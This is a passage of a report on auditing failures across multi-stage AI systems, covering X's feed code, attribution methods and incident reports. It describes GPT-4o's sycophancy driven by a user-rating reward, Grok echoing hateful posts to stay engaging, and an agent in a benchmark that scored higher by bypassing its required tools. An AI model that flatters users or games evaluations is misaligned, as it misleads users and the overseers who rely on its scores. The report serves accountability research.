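Keeta also judges each decision by what the model could have known at the time. In one example, a tool reported only that an order was "not picked up", but the reply said the food was still being prepared. The corrected reply can drop this claim, but it cannot include the order's true status if the company learned it only later. By the same principle, an audit would not blame a stage for failing to use information it never received. Applying this principle requires the recorded inputs that Chen and colleagues found valuable.

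Over five rounds of training, the share of inspected conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that the process as a whole works, but it does not measure how often the attributions are correct. By design, unresolved cases stay in the total but count as neither failures nor successes, so the true defect rate is probably higher.

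Step records can also lead to a repair. In *One Step at a Time* (2026), a customer-service agent that followed a written procedure step by step had an accuracy penalty of 14 points in pilot runs. The traces showed that the procedure checked whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was already resolved, which made the agent favor escalation even though nobody had decided it should. Swapping the two checks reduced the penalty to 4 points.

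### When the system succeeds at the wrong thing

All these methods start from a failure. Under Jin and colleagues' definition, a successful run has no root cause because there is no failure to reverse. If the health assistant's owner measures success by clicks, an answer that omits the kidney warning but earns a click counts as a success, and even a perfect attribution method would find no faulty step.

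In Keeta's inspection, reviewers compare the agent's conduct with written policy, which goes further than testing the final outcome. But if the policy favours the company too much, for instance by making refunds hard to get, reviewers will usually find that an agent following it behaved as expected. They can catch a policy that contradicts itself more easily than one that consistently serves the wrong goal.

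Reading the traces of successful runs can reveal such cases, which the score alone can hide. In warehouse inspection, one of the test areas in *One Step at a Time*, the version with its whole procedure in the prompt scored higher than the step-by-step version. The traces showed that it did so by bypassing the tools it was supposed to use, and the researchers excluded that area from their results.

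An auditor can therefore begin by replacing the company's definition of success. For the health assistant, a pharmacist could list the warnings that an answer to each question must contain. Scoring old runs against that list would reclassify some of the company's successes as failures, and the auditor could then use the methods above to look for the faulty step in those runs.

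## What the code and outputs of a deployed feed reveal

The methods in the previous section depend on traces, which companies rarely share with outsiders. X is a partial exception because it has published much of the code behind its For You feed, first in 2023 and several times since. Researchers have also spent years recording what the feed shows. For You is probably the best-documented cascade in commercial use, so it is a good test of how far code and outputs can replace a trace.

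### Reading the code from the end

Audits of source code are rare. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak found only one that inspected the code, and it covered news apps. Their own audit examines the version of the For You code that X published in September 2025. It has about 615,000 lines, and even someone who read all of them would miss the settings that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer therefore start from the finished timeline and work backwards:

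1. They list the components that X describes as live or new, such as those that use Grok, its language model.
2. They find the code that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to each of these components.
3. They check that the feed X serves can actually reach the component, and set aside any code that it cannot reach.
4. For each piece of information that the component uses, they go upstream until they find the source or the trail leaves the published code.
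5. They grade the component and record every missing source as a dead end.

Bekavac and Mayer used X's public statements only to decide where to look, and based every finding on the code. They used Claude models to trace references between files, then checked each claim themselves.

| Grade | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that scales an account's reputation to between 0 and 100 |
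| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| III, interface only | A call to an outside model or service, and the kind of result it returns | The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts |
| IV, opaque | Only a name | The table that lists "evergreen" posts |

The grades measure how much of a component an auditor can see, not how important the component is. A grade II component may be missing only one number, but its behavior can depend on that number.

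### One reply on its way to the feed

Each time a user opens the feed, X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Bekavac and Mayer trace how the system processes one of them, a reply by an author who pays for X's blue checkmark and whom the user does not follow.

1. **Sourcing.** A service merges posts from about 35 sources outside the viewer's network. Settings outside the code determine which sources run and how many posts each supplies (grade II). Several sources query outside indexes (grade III).
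2. **Early filters.** Fixed rules remove posts that are more than 48 hours old, duplicates, or posts that the viewer has already seen (grade I).
3. **Added information.** Outside services supply the author's verification status, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels (grade III).
4. **Ranking.** An outside model called Navi predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a reply (grade III). The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results, but X sets the weights elsewhere (grade II).
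5. **Rescoring.** One factor lowers the score because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and another because the post is a reply. Both are 0.75 by default, which leaves 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of the score (grade II).
6. **Later filters.** If X has switched them on, four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violent. The rules are visible (grade II), but the process that produces the labels is not (grade III).
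7. **Mixing.** The code combines the ranked posts with about twenty other modules, such as advertisements, at fixed positions (grade I). One of them, a video carousel, comes from a product whose code X has not released (grade IV).

An auditor can use this code to work out exactly why a three-day-old post is missing. Explaining why one fresh post ranks above another is much harder, because the ranking depends on a model and weights that the code doesn't include.

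All 30 weights default to zero, and with these defaults the weighted sum is zero for every post. X can set 22 of the weights anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000, so the code doesn't determine whether those reactions count for or against a post.

### The weights carry the objective

A simplified example shows how much is missing without them. Suppose the model predicts only likes and replies. Post A is a joke, with a 35% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B is a question about a local election, with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. The code computes

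$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}} \times P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{reply}} \times P(\text{reply}).$$

| Invented weights (like, reply) | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10 | 0.45 | 0.35 | A, the joke |
| 1, 20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | B, the question |

Both rows use the same code and predictions. B is 30 percentage points less likely than A to get a like and 2 points more likely to get a reply, so B comes first whenever a reply counts more than 15 times as much as a like. The same program could be used by someone who wants a feed that people enjoy or someone who wants a feed that people argue in, with different weights for likes and replies.

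In 2023, a document that accompanied the first release gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, 27 times as much. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* calls this the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. With the 2023 weights, B would rank above A, scoring 0.43 to A's 0.31.

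However, the release lacked key parameters, feature sets and the trained models, or included them only in abstract form, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. An auditor therefore could not calculate the score of a real post, but could still compare the value of two reactions.

### Thirteen dead ends and 36 false ones

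Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in the 2025 code that the feed can reach.

| What is missing | Dead ends | What an auditor cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Two ranking models, and the services or settings behind the interest and reputation scores | 4 | How the system predicts a user's reactions |
| The values of the 30 weights | 1 | Which reactions the system rewards |
| Grok's prompts and model, its label definitions and its topic codes | 3 | How a post gets a label |
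| Two collections of "evergreen" content, the source of some verification flags, and a video product | 4 | Who or what gets special treatment, and why |
| Switches for Grok, one of the ranking models, evergreen sources and logging | 1 | Which mechanisms are running |

The evergreen collections are a possible entry point for objectives near the start of the cascade. Posts that X has selected for them can enter the candidate pool by additional routes, including one across national borders. These routes are off by default, and the code does not show who selects the posts or by what criteria. Bekavac and Mayer suggest using the 13 dead ends as a list of requests under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to some non-public data.

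Without the reachability check, the list would have been longer and partly wrong. X rebuilt the feed around one main pipeline in 2025 but left three older pipelines in the published files. These contain 36 references to parameters that the release no longer defines, so they look like dead ends. Among them are filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and websites, and a rule that helped posts by verified authors reach people who did not follow them. An auditor who only searched the files could have reported that X suppresses its competitors, based on code the feed can no longer reach.

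The check follows the connections in the published code, which may differ from the code X runs. It can rule out a finding about abandoned code, but it cannot prove that a reachable component is active.

The blue checkmark shows how an objective can become harder to see. In March 2023, anyone could see that the code multiplied the scores of paying authors by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that a post's reach also depends on how users respond to it, so doubling the score does not simply double the reach.

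By 2025, X had removed the boost, but the ranking model still received the author's verification status. It could have learned to favour paying authors, rank them lower or ignore the checkmark. To find out, Bekavac and Mayer would ask X to score matched posts with the verification status switched on and off, which is a matched-pair test on a single stage.

### What changed with Grok's labels

In the 2023 system, purpose-built classifiers made the safety decisions. X published the training code and the names of the eight labels for one that detects abuse, but not the data or the trained model. A researcher with access to such a classifier could have examined how it separates abusive posts from others, and would have got the same result each time they ran it on the same post.

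The 2025 code can attach 13 pieces of information from Grok to every post, including labels for spam, violence and low quality. Four filters can remove posts with certain labels, the ranking model receives labels as inputs, and one rescoring factor also uses them. With a full trace, an auditor could easily find a removal. To find out whether a label made the ranking model give a post a lower score, the auditor would have to change the label and rerun the model.

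The release doesn't define "spam", "low quality" or "slop". Whoever wrote Grok's prompts and trained the model set the criteria, and the rest of the pipeline receives only the result. An auditor can't reliably infer the criteria from a label's name. Bekavac and Mayer mention that Meta's AI agent Muse has a list of blocked websites with "safety" in its name, and that the list includes the BBC, the Associated Press and *The New York Times*.

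Publishing the prompts and the model would help, but it would not make past decisions reproducible, because a language model can label the same post differently on a second run. X generates each post's labels once and stores them. To explain why a particular post disappeared, an auditor would need the stored label as well as the prompt.

One label records whether a post leans left, right or neither. According to a comment in the code, X uses it only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, rescoring factor or model input that contradicts this. But the system can log how many posts of each kind it served to each user, and the release does not show what X does with those logs. The logging and the whole Grok layer are off by default, so the code shows only how Grok's labels could affect a feed.

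### Do the releases of 2026 fill the gaps?

X published a rewritten system in a new repository in January 2026. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine it, because they had already begun their audit and X's help pages still referred to the older code. The new code therefore should not be used to cross items off their list of 13 dead ends, but it can be checked for the same kinds of gaps.

According to X, the new system uses a Grok-based model to predict engagement and has no hand-engineered features and few hand-written rules. This leaves less for an auditor to read, because preferences that might once have been rules are now more likely to be inside a trained model. The January release did not include that model, as Bessi (2026) noted in *xAI*, so people could read the code but not run it. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm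 source code drops* (2026). The update that Bessi describes came in May, almost four months after the January release, and included what X (2026) calls a runnable pipeline.

The release of 13 August disclosed much more. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* carried a report that the release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger and included the ranking weights, the filters and a ranker that outsiders can run. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports about sixty predictions in this version, each with its own weight.

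*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that a reply was now worth 5 points and a like 0.5, so a reply counted 10 times as much as a like, down from 27 times. In the example with two posts, the joke would now beat the question by 0.225 to 0.175. An auditor who had the formula but not the weights would have seen no difference between 2023 and 2026, because X still added up weighted predictions.

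The weights keep changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's reading of the early December release, gives 0.708 points for a like and 20 for a reply between two people who follow each other. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" went from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in that release, with three other values in between. An audit therefore needs the weights that were in use on the day the feed was shown.

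Only the ratios between weights affect the order, since doubling every weight would double every score. The penalty for "not interested" grew by 29% between August and December, but the weight for a like grew faster, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. One extra percentage point in the chance of "not interested" now cancels almost 79 points in the chance of a like.

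A large weight can still have little effect if the reaction is rare. A report has a weight of −234 points, but a post with a predicted 1 in 10,000 chance of being reported loses only 0.02 points, about as much as it gains from a 3% chance of a like. To find out what the feed rewards in practice, an auditor needs typical predictions as well as the weights, so a ranker that outsiders can run is very useful.

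The August release also gave users some evidence from the live system. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool that shows people the labels on their account or posts that might limit visibility. Users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a summary. The summary shows which labels X applied, but not why Grok or another classifier applied them, or how many readers a post lost as a result.

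X recently added labels for posts that push people to reply, and it says in its description that such posts get no points for predicted replies. Mick could not find the last switch that would put this rule into effect, but suspects the switch is on because X now looks up these labels for 200 posts whenever it builds a feed. This is a sensible guess, but a company could also look up labels to test a rule before using it.

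Published code also cannot prove that X runs it. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported in July that Musk planned to publish the entire codebase after a security review and invite outside reviewers to compare it with the running system. For an audit, that comparison would be more useful than another large release. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI doubted that publishing part of the code would bring clarity, since it was unclear how Grok helps to prioritise posts.

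### What the feed's outputs show

Outputs come from the system that X runs, including its unpublished models and settings. Researchers can collect outputs by creating test accounts, controlling whom the accounts follow and what they click on, and recording what appears in their feeds. If two accounts differ in only one respect, that difference probably causes any consistent difference between their feeds.

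Bekavac and Mayer summarise several output studies of the platform. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara used test accounts and found that new users' default feeds leaned right during the 2024 US presidential election. Huszár and colleagues, who did not use test accounts, found in Twitter's own 2022 study that the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of seven countries.

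Such results rarely show which stage is responsible. Suppose 60% of the political posts in a test account's feed lean right. This could happen if 60% of the candidate posts leaned right and the ranker treated both sides alike, or if the candidate posts were evenly split and the ranker made right-leaning posts 1.5 times as likely to appear as left-leaning ones. The feeds would look the same, but the company would need to change its sources in the first case and its ranker in the second.

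An experiment can show whether the feed causes an effect, but it may still treat the whole cascade as one unit. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment in 2023 with nearly 5,000 X users. Turning on the For You feed made users' political opinions more conservative, and the effect persisted after they returned to the chronological feed. For You differs from the chronological feed in both sourcing and ranking, since it adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and reorders the rest, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of sourcing from those of ranking. Because the effect persisted, an auditor who only switched the algorithm off and waited for opinions to change back could wrongly conclude that it had done nothing.

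Outputs and code are more useful together. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that found the feed treats outrage as interest. The published formula may be one cause, because it gives points for a predicted reply whether the reply is friendly or furious. But the sources could also be supplying too many infuriating posts, and testing either explanation requires changing one stage while keeping the others the same.

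### Rebuilding one stage

Li and Gao did this in a simulation. They built a smaller version of the 2023 ranker and trained it on posts about the 2024 US election, drawn from a collection of 40 million. For each post, the ranker predicts the chances of a like, a repost, a reply and a quote (a repost with a comment). A rule combines these four predictions into a score, and a simulator converts the score into views and the views into reactions. Li and Gao then changed only the rule that combines the predictions.

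The researchers labeled a post low-credibility if it linked to sites on a list of unreliable sources and high-credibility if it linked to mainstream news outlets. They did not check whether individual posts were true. Only 2.2% of the collected posts had either label. Low-credibility posts drew fewer replies than high-credibility posts with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the combined replies, reposts and quotes for low-credibility posts, compared with 46% for high-credibility posts.

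Li and Gao argue that the problem is not mainly the size of the weights but the fact that the system adds the points together. In a sum, enough predicted likes can always make up for a lack of replies. They therefore tested a gate, which reduces a post's score if its points from replies and quotes, $S_{\text{slow}}$, fall below a threshold $\theta$:

$$S_{\text{gated}} = S \times \sigma\!\left(\frac{S_{\text{slow}} - \theta}{s}\right).$$

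Here $S$ is the usual sum, $s$ controls how sharply the gate opens, and $\sigma$ produces a number between 0 and 1. In the two-post example with the August weights, the joke gets 0.05 points from replies and the question gets 0.15. With $\theta = 0.1$ and $s = 0.05$, the gate multiplies their scores by 0.27 and 0.73. The joke falls from 0.225 to 0.06 and the question from 0.175 to 0.13, so the question now ranks first, even though the weights have not changed.

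In the simulation, the gate shifted the difference in average exposure between high- and low-credibility posts by about 38 views per post in favour of the high-credibility ones. For comparison, a post with a typical score got about 100 views. Halving the weight for replies shifted the difference by 1.5 views in favour of low-credibility posts. Li and Gao then tried 2,083 combinations of weights. About 74% of them favoured low-credibility posts more than the 2023 weights did, and none reached 80% of the gate's effect. An auditor should therefore examine the form of the rule as well as its weights, since some objectives are difficult or impossible to express as a weighted sum.

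They also tested the reply and quote weights from August 2026. These barely changed the order of posts and had no clear effect on the difference in exposure, so pairs that swap places, like the joke and the question, must have been uncommon in their data or close together in the ranking. But the test covered only four reactions, while X's new system predicts about sixty, including "not interested" and reports.

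The paper's title suggests more than this evidence supports. Low-credibility posts already received only about a third as many views on average as high-credibility ones, both on X and in the simulation. The paper found that they would do even worse under a rule that required replies, but it did not find that X shows them more often than mainstream news.

The simulator allocated views fairly realistically. It gave low-credibility posts 22.1% of the views that went to labelled original posts, compared with 20.6% on X. But the rebuilt ranker had 18 inputs per post instead of several thousand, and the simulation left out how X finds candidate posts. Only the scoring rule changed, so it must have caused the difference in the simulation. Whether the gate would have a similar effect on X depends on what the other stages send to the ranker and how real users respond.

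### Reordering the feed from outside

Outsiders can also change a real feed without X's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder posts after X had chosen them but before users saw them. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other political party, and the reordering meant that some users saw fewer of these posts and others saw more.

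The experiment, which appeared in *Science*, lasted ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign and had 1,256 participants. Seeing fewer hostile posts made their feelings towards the other party warmer, and seeing more made them colder, in each case by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers detected no difference between supporters of the two parties.

This experiment resembles a repair test at the last stage, but it measures changes in people's attitudes instead of their ratings of the feed. Random assignment makes the result strong evidence that the selection and order of posts affect users. Outsiders can also repeat the method on other platforms that run in a browser, even if the company publishes no code.

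However, an extension can only work with what the platform sends to the browser, so it cannot bring back a calm post that X's early stages dropped. The experiment also doesn't show why the hostile posts were in the feed. The sources may have supplied many of them, the model may have predicted many replies to them, or the scoring may have given those replies too much weight. To separate these explanations, X would have to change one stage at a time for randomly chosen users, for example by lowering the weight for replies while keeping the sources and the prediction model unchanged.

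## Incident reports from deployed AI systems

Companies can change one stage of their own systems at a time, and after a public failure they sometimes publish what they found. Their reports can include facts that outsiders can't get from code or outputs, such as which setting changed and when, what the tests had shown, and why managers went ahead with the change. But companies decide what to investigate and publish, and they benefit if the cause sounds accidental and already fixed.

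### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers every step from training to the release decision.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that rate each answer. The update changed how the model used feedback, memory of earlier chats, and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

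As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.30 points above a flattering one, and each of the three changes shifts the difference by 0.12 points towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.18 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.06 after all three. Testing the changes one at a time can miss this reversal, and making repairs one at a time can likewise miss a gain that appears only when they are combined.

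The update then passed through four steps before release:

1. **Offline tests** covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. None of the tests required for release tracked flattery, although OpenAI's written principles discourage it and staff had discussed the risk.
2. **Expert testers** tried the model by hand. Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery.
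3. **An A/B test** gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.
4. **The release decision** set the testers' doubts against the good test results, and OpenAI chose to launch.

The user trial could not independently check the new reward, because both relied on the same kind of rating. If users give a thumbs-up to 60% of flattering answers and 50% of frank ones, training on the reward pushes the model towards flattery, which then raises its score in the trial. A larger trial would have had the same bias and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

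OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the old model the next day. Restoring it reversed all the changes at once, so it could not show which of them mattered.

OpenAI knew the dates, the missing test and the reasons for its decision firsthand, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" is that each change "may have played a part", and it says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It published this account on 2 May and reported no experiment in which it retrained the model without one of the changes.

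### A habit traced to one reward

A year later, OpenAI published stronger evidence about a less serious fault. According to *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later models used it even more. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its responses used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

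OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. This is more direct evidence than the company gave for GPT-4o, although the answers may also have differed in other ways.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also increased without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI infers that the habit spread through training, partly because engineers reused the model's answers as training examples. It also found many creature words in the training data for GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but used those words more than its predecessor. A learned preference can outlast the feature that introduced it, as with the health assistant's bonus for company pages.

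### Several changes behind one complaint

In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | The tool seemed less intelligent |
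| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, which a bug repeated at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | The tool became forgetful and repetitive |
| A length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Code quality fell |

All three changes were meant to save time or text. The first two overlapped for 12 days, and each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. An investigator looking for a single cause could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. The bug continued for three days after Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, and any complaints in that period would have suggested that the changed default had not contributed to the decline.

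The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for staff to reproduce. When Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

The length limit allowed 25 words between uses of a tool and 100 in the final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure their effects, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance with the limit in place. Anthropic reports this drop on only one test, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Anthropic also says that the limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes, but gives no separate results for those changes. The health assistant's 120-word limit could likewise pass its tests if none of them checked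 for the kidney warning.

### Grok and the code around the model

xAI, the company that develops Grok, has blamed several failures on instructions rather than on the model. Besides labelling posts in X's feed, Grok replies publicly to users who tag its account. In February 2025 it briefly blocked results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. As Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made an unapproved change to the prompt.

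In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the review process. xAI did not name the person or disclose the wording, but promised to publish its prompts from then on.

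Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) preserves a copy of the first system prompt files xAI published for Grok. They show that the bot had at least two stages, one that supplied a "post analysis" and another that used it to write a reply. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found no sign of political influence in the published files. However, xAI released them after the incident, and they don't show what produced the analysis.

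Landymore reports in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* that Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, guessed before the release that the political instruction was in that earlier stage. The two-stage design fits this guess but doesn't confirm it. Grok's explanations are poor evidence because a language model can invent them and because Grok cited users' posts and news reports about the incident.

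In July 2025, the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. The update added old instructions to those the bot received and ran for 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions and blamed three of them, which told the bot:

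- to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct
- to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering
- to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led the bot to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread. The company published no figures from its tests. Jewish Insider reported that Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told lawmakers the incident involved no change to the model's parameters or training. Lim called it "a bug, plain and simple". A bug can explain how the instructions came back, but not why someone had earlier told the bot to put so much weight on being engaging.

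Outsiders could check parts of this account. *No, Grok, No*, by thezvi, noted that by all reports Grok had behaved normally in private chats, which supports xAI's claim that the fault was specific to the public bot. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* found that the "tell it like it is" line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. This fits the explanation that old code added hidden instructions, but it also means the files xAI had promised in May did not contain all the instructions the bot received.

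The published prompts also show a change that xAI's explanation leaves out. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI told Grok over the 4 July weekend not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The instruction required such claims to be well substantiated, and xAI removed it on the night of 8 July, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*. thezvi describes partisan answers after an upgrade that weekend, and the 7 July code update could not have caused any answers given before it.

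Musk gave a different explanation in a post quoted by News From The States, saying that his team had spent hours on the system prompt but that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model. Both explanations could be partly right. Removing the three lines may have stopped the behaviour even if a model with different training would have ignored them. Giving the same lines to several models would test this.

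xAI also says that it normally tests the complete bot before releasing changes, according to the copy of its statement in *Groks instructies*. It does not say whether the update of 7 July went through those tests. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked whether tests before the May and July updates had shown signs of antisemitism, something outsiders could not find out for themselves.

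The incident then affected another product, Grok 4, through web search. When users asked the new model for its surname, it found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", according to an xAI statement reproduced by Willison (2025). xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and this time the new instruction appeared in the published prompts.

Outsiders can detect some changes without the company's help. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports repeated tests of how far Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In these tests, the web version's average score rose from 33 in October 2025 to 71 two weeks later, with no documented update, while the developer version averaged 24.8 both times. Such tests can show when a change happened and narrow down where, but they can't identify the instruction or setting responsible.

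The prompts a company publishes may not match the ones it deploys. xAI had last updated its published prompts in November 2025, according to a September 2026 list of its public files. In five Anthropic releases studied in *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), leaked prompts were five to eight times as long as the published ones.

### A catalogue of 150 incidents

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collects 97 incidents from 12 open-source projects and 53 anonymised incidents from companies. Each incident involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented root cause, and either affected users or alerted on-call staff.

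Two researchers independently labelled each incident's cause, its path through the system and how people detected it. They then grouped the labels into 23 failure modes. They reached high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) only after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so two readers working separately would probably agree less often.

| Category | Incidents | Examples of failure modes |
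|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | Outdated search index, questions unlike the documents |
| Generation | 31 | Invented facts after poor retrieval, wrong output format |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool delays everything, a tool changes its data format |
| Orchestration (directing the parts) | 28 | Endless retries, agents left without resources |
| Integration | 24 | Errors in converting data types or text encodings |

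Paul and Nandy place all 23 failure modes at the boundaries between parts, though they name only 15. That description fits best when each part works but the parts no longer match. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new model while the old model still processed the questions. The average similarity between questions and retrieved pages fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever still returned the usual number of pages, and the generator wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones for nine days, until a user complained. But other failures, such as an answer in the wrong format, can start inside a single part.

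At least one of the recorded causes is doubtful. A confidence threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between two programming languages, failed an exact equality test and caused the system to drop 23% of its results. In the standard number format of both languages, these are the same number, so the test should have passed. The system may have compared the numbers as text, or the cause may have been something else.

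Paul and Nandy also built a six-part system, introduced one fault for each failure mode and ran every scenario 100 times with and without each safeguard. Circuit breakers, which stop calling a part after repeated errors, reduced the number of parts a fault reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Quality checks between parts caught 73% of silent failures. With three or more safeguards, average recovery time fell from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes.

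These results show that the safeguards can work, but the percentages may not hold for other systems. The researchers chose both the faults and the safeguards, and repeating a fault 100 times provides little evidence about other faults of the same kind. They also acknowledge that they compared the safeguards only with basic monitoring, not with the automatic retries that many companies already use.

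The checks also target malfunctions rather than wrong goals. One check requires the retrieved pages to have an average similarity of at least 0.62 to the question. It would have caught the mismatched index but not the health assistant's bonus for company pages, because those pages are relevant to the question.

The catalogue cannot show how common each kind of failure is, because it includes only incidents whose root cause engineers documented. Suppose retrievers cause 200 incidents in a year and generators cause 500, and engineers document the root cause of half the retrieval incidents but only a tenth of the generation incidents. The catalogue would contain 100 retrieval incidents and 50 generation incidents, although generation failures were 2.5 times as common. It also does not record how many requests the systems handled without trouble, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from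 it.

About half of the incidents were silent: the system passed its health checks while giving wrong results. People took 4.2 days on average to notice silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true average must be longer, because this one excludes failures nobody has noticed yet. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, and programmers can tell when a tool forgets their instructions. But a user of the health assistant who never sees the kidney warning has no reason to complain, and may even give the answer a thumbs-up.

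## How audits and laws assign responsibility across a system

Audits are meant to find failures that users don't notice, but identifying the responsible stage doesn't settle who has to answer for the failure. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses a definition of accountability in which a forum, such as a manager or a regulator, can demand information about what happened, discuss it with the responsible party, and impose a sanction. Traces and repair tests supply only the information. The discussion and sanctions have to come from audit practice and the law, which still deal more with single models than with the systems companies build from them.

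### Audits of how the parts fit together

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed the literature on system integration audits. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Of these, 38 (65.5%) propose or conceptualise an approach rather than apply an existing one, so there are many designs for such audits but little evidence of what they find. They searched the databases in November 2024, so the review misses Bekavac and Mayer's audit of X's code and most of the work on traces.

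The audits take place at three sites.

| Site | Example from the review | Equivalent in the health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Between components of one system | Does sending patient records to a diagnostic model introduce formatting errors? | The retriever's list going to the reranker |
| Between a system and its surroundings | How do doctors use a diagnostic tool's advice when deciding whom to treat first? | Users acting on the answer |
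| Between AI systems | How do a commercial language model's summaries affect a separate model that predicts patients' risks? | The rented generator inside the company's product |

The third site is the least developed. Davis and colleagues found that audits usually examined the supplier's model and the finished product separately, and that the two companies rarely traced the whole chain together.

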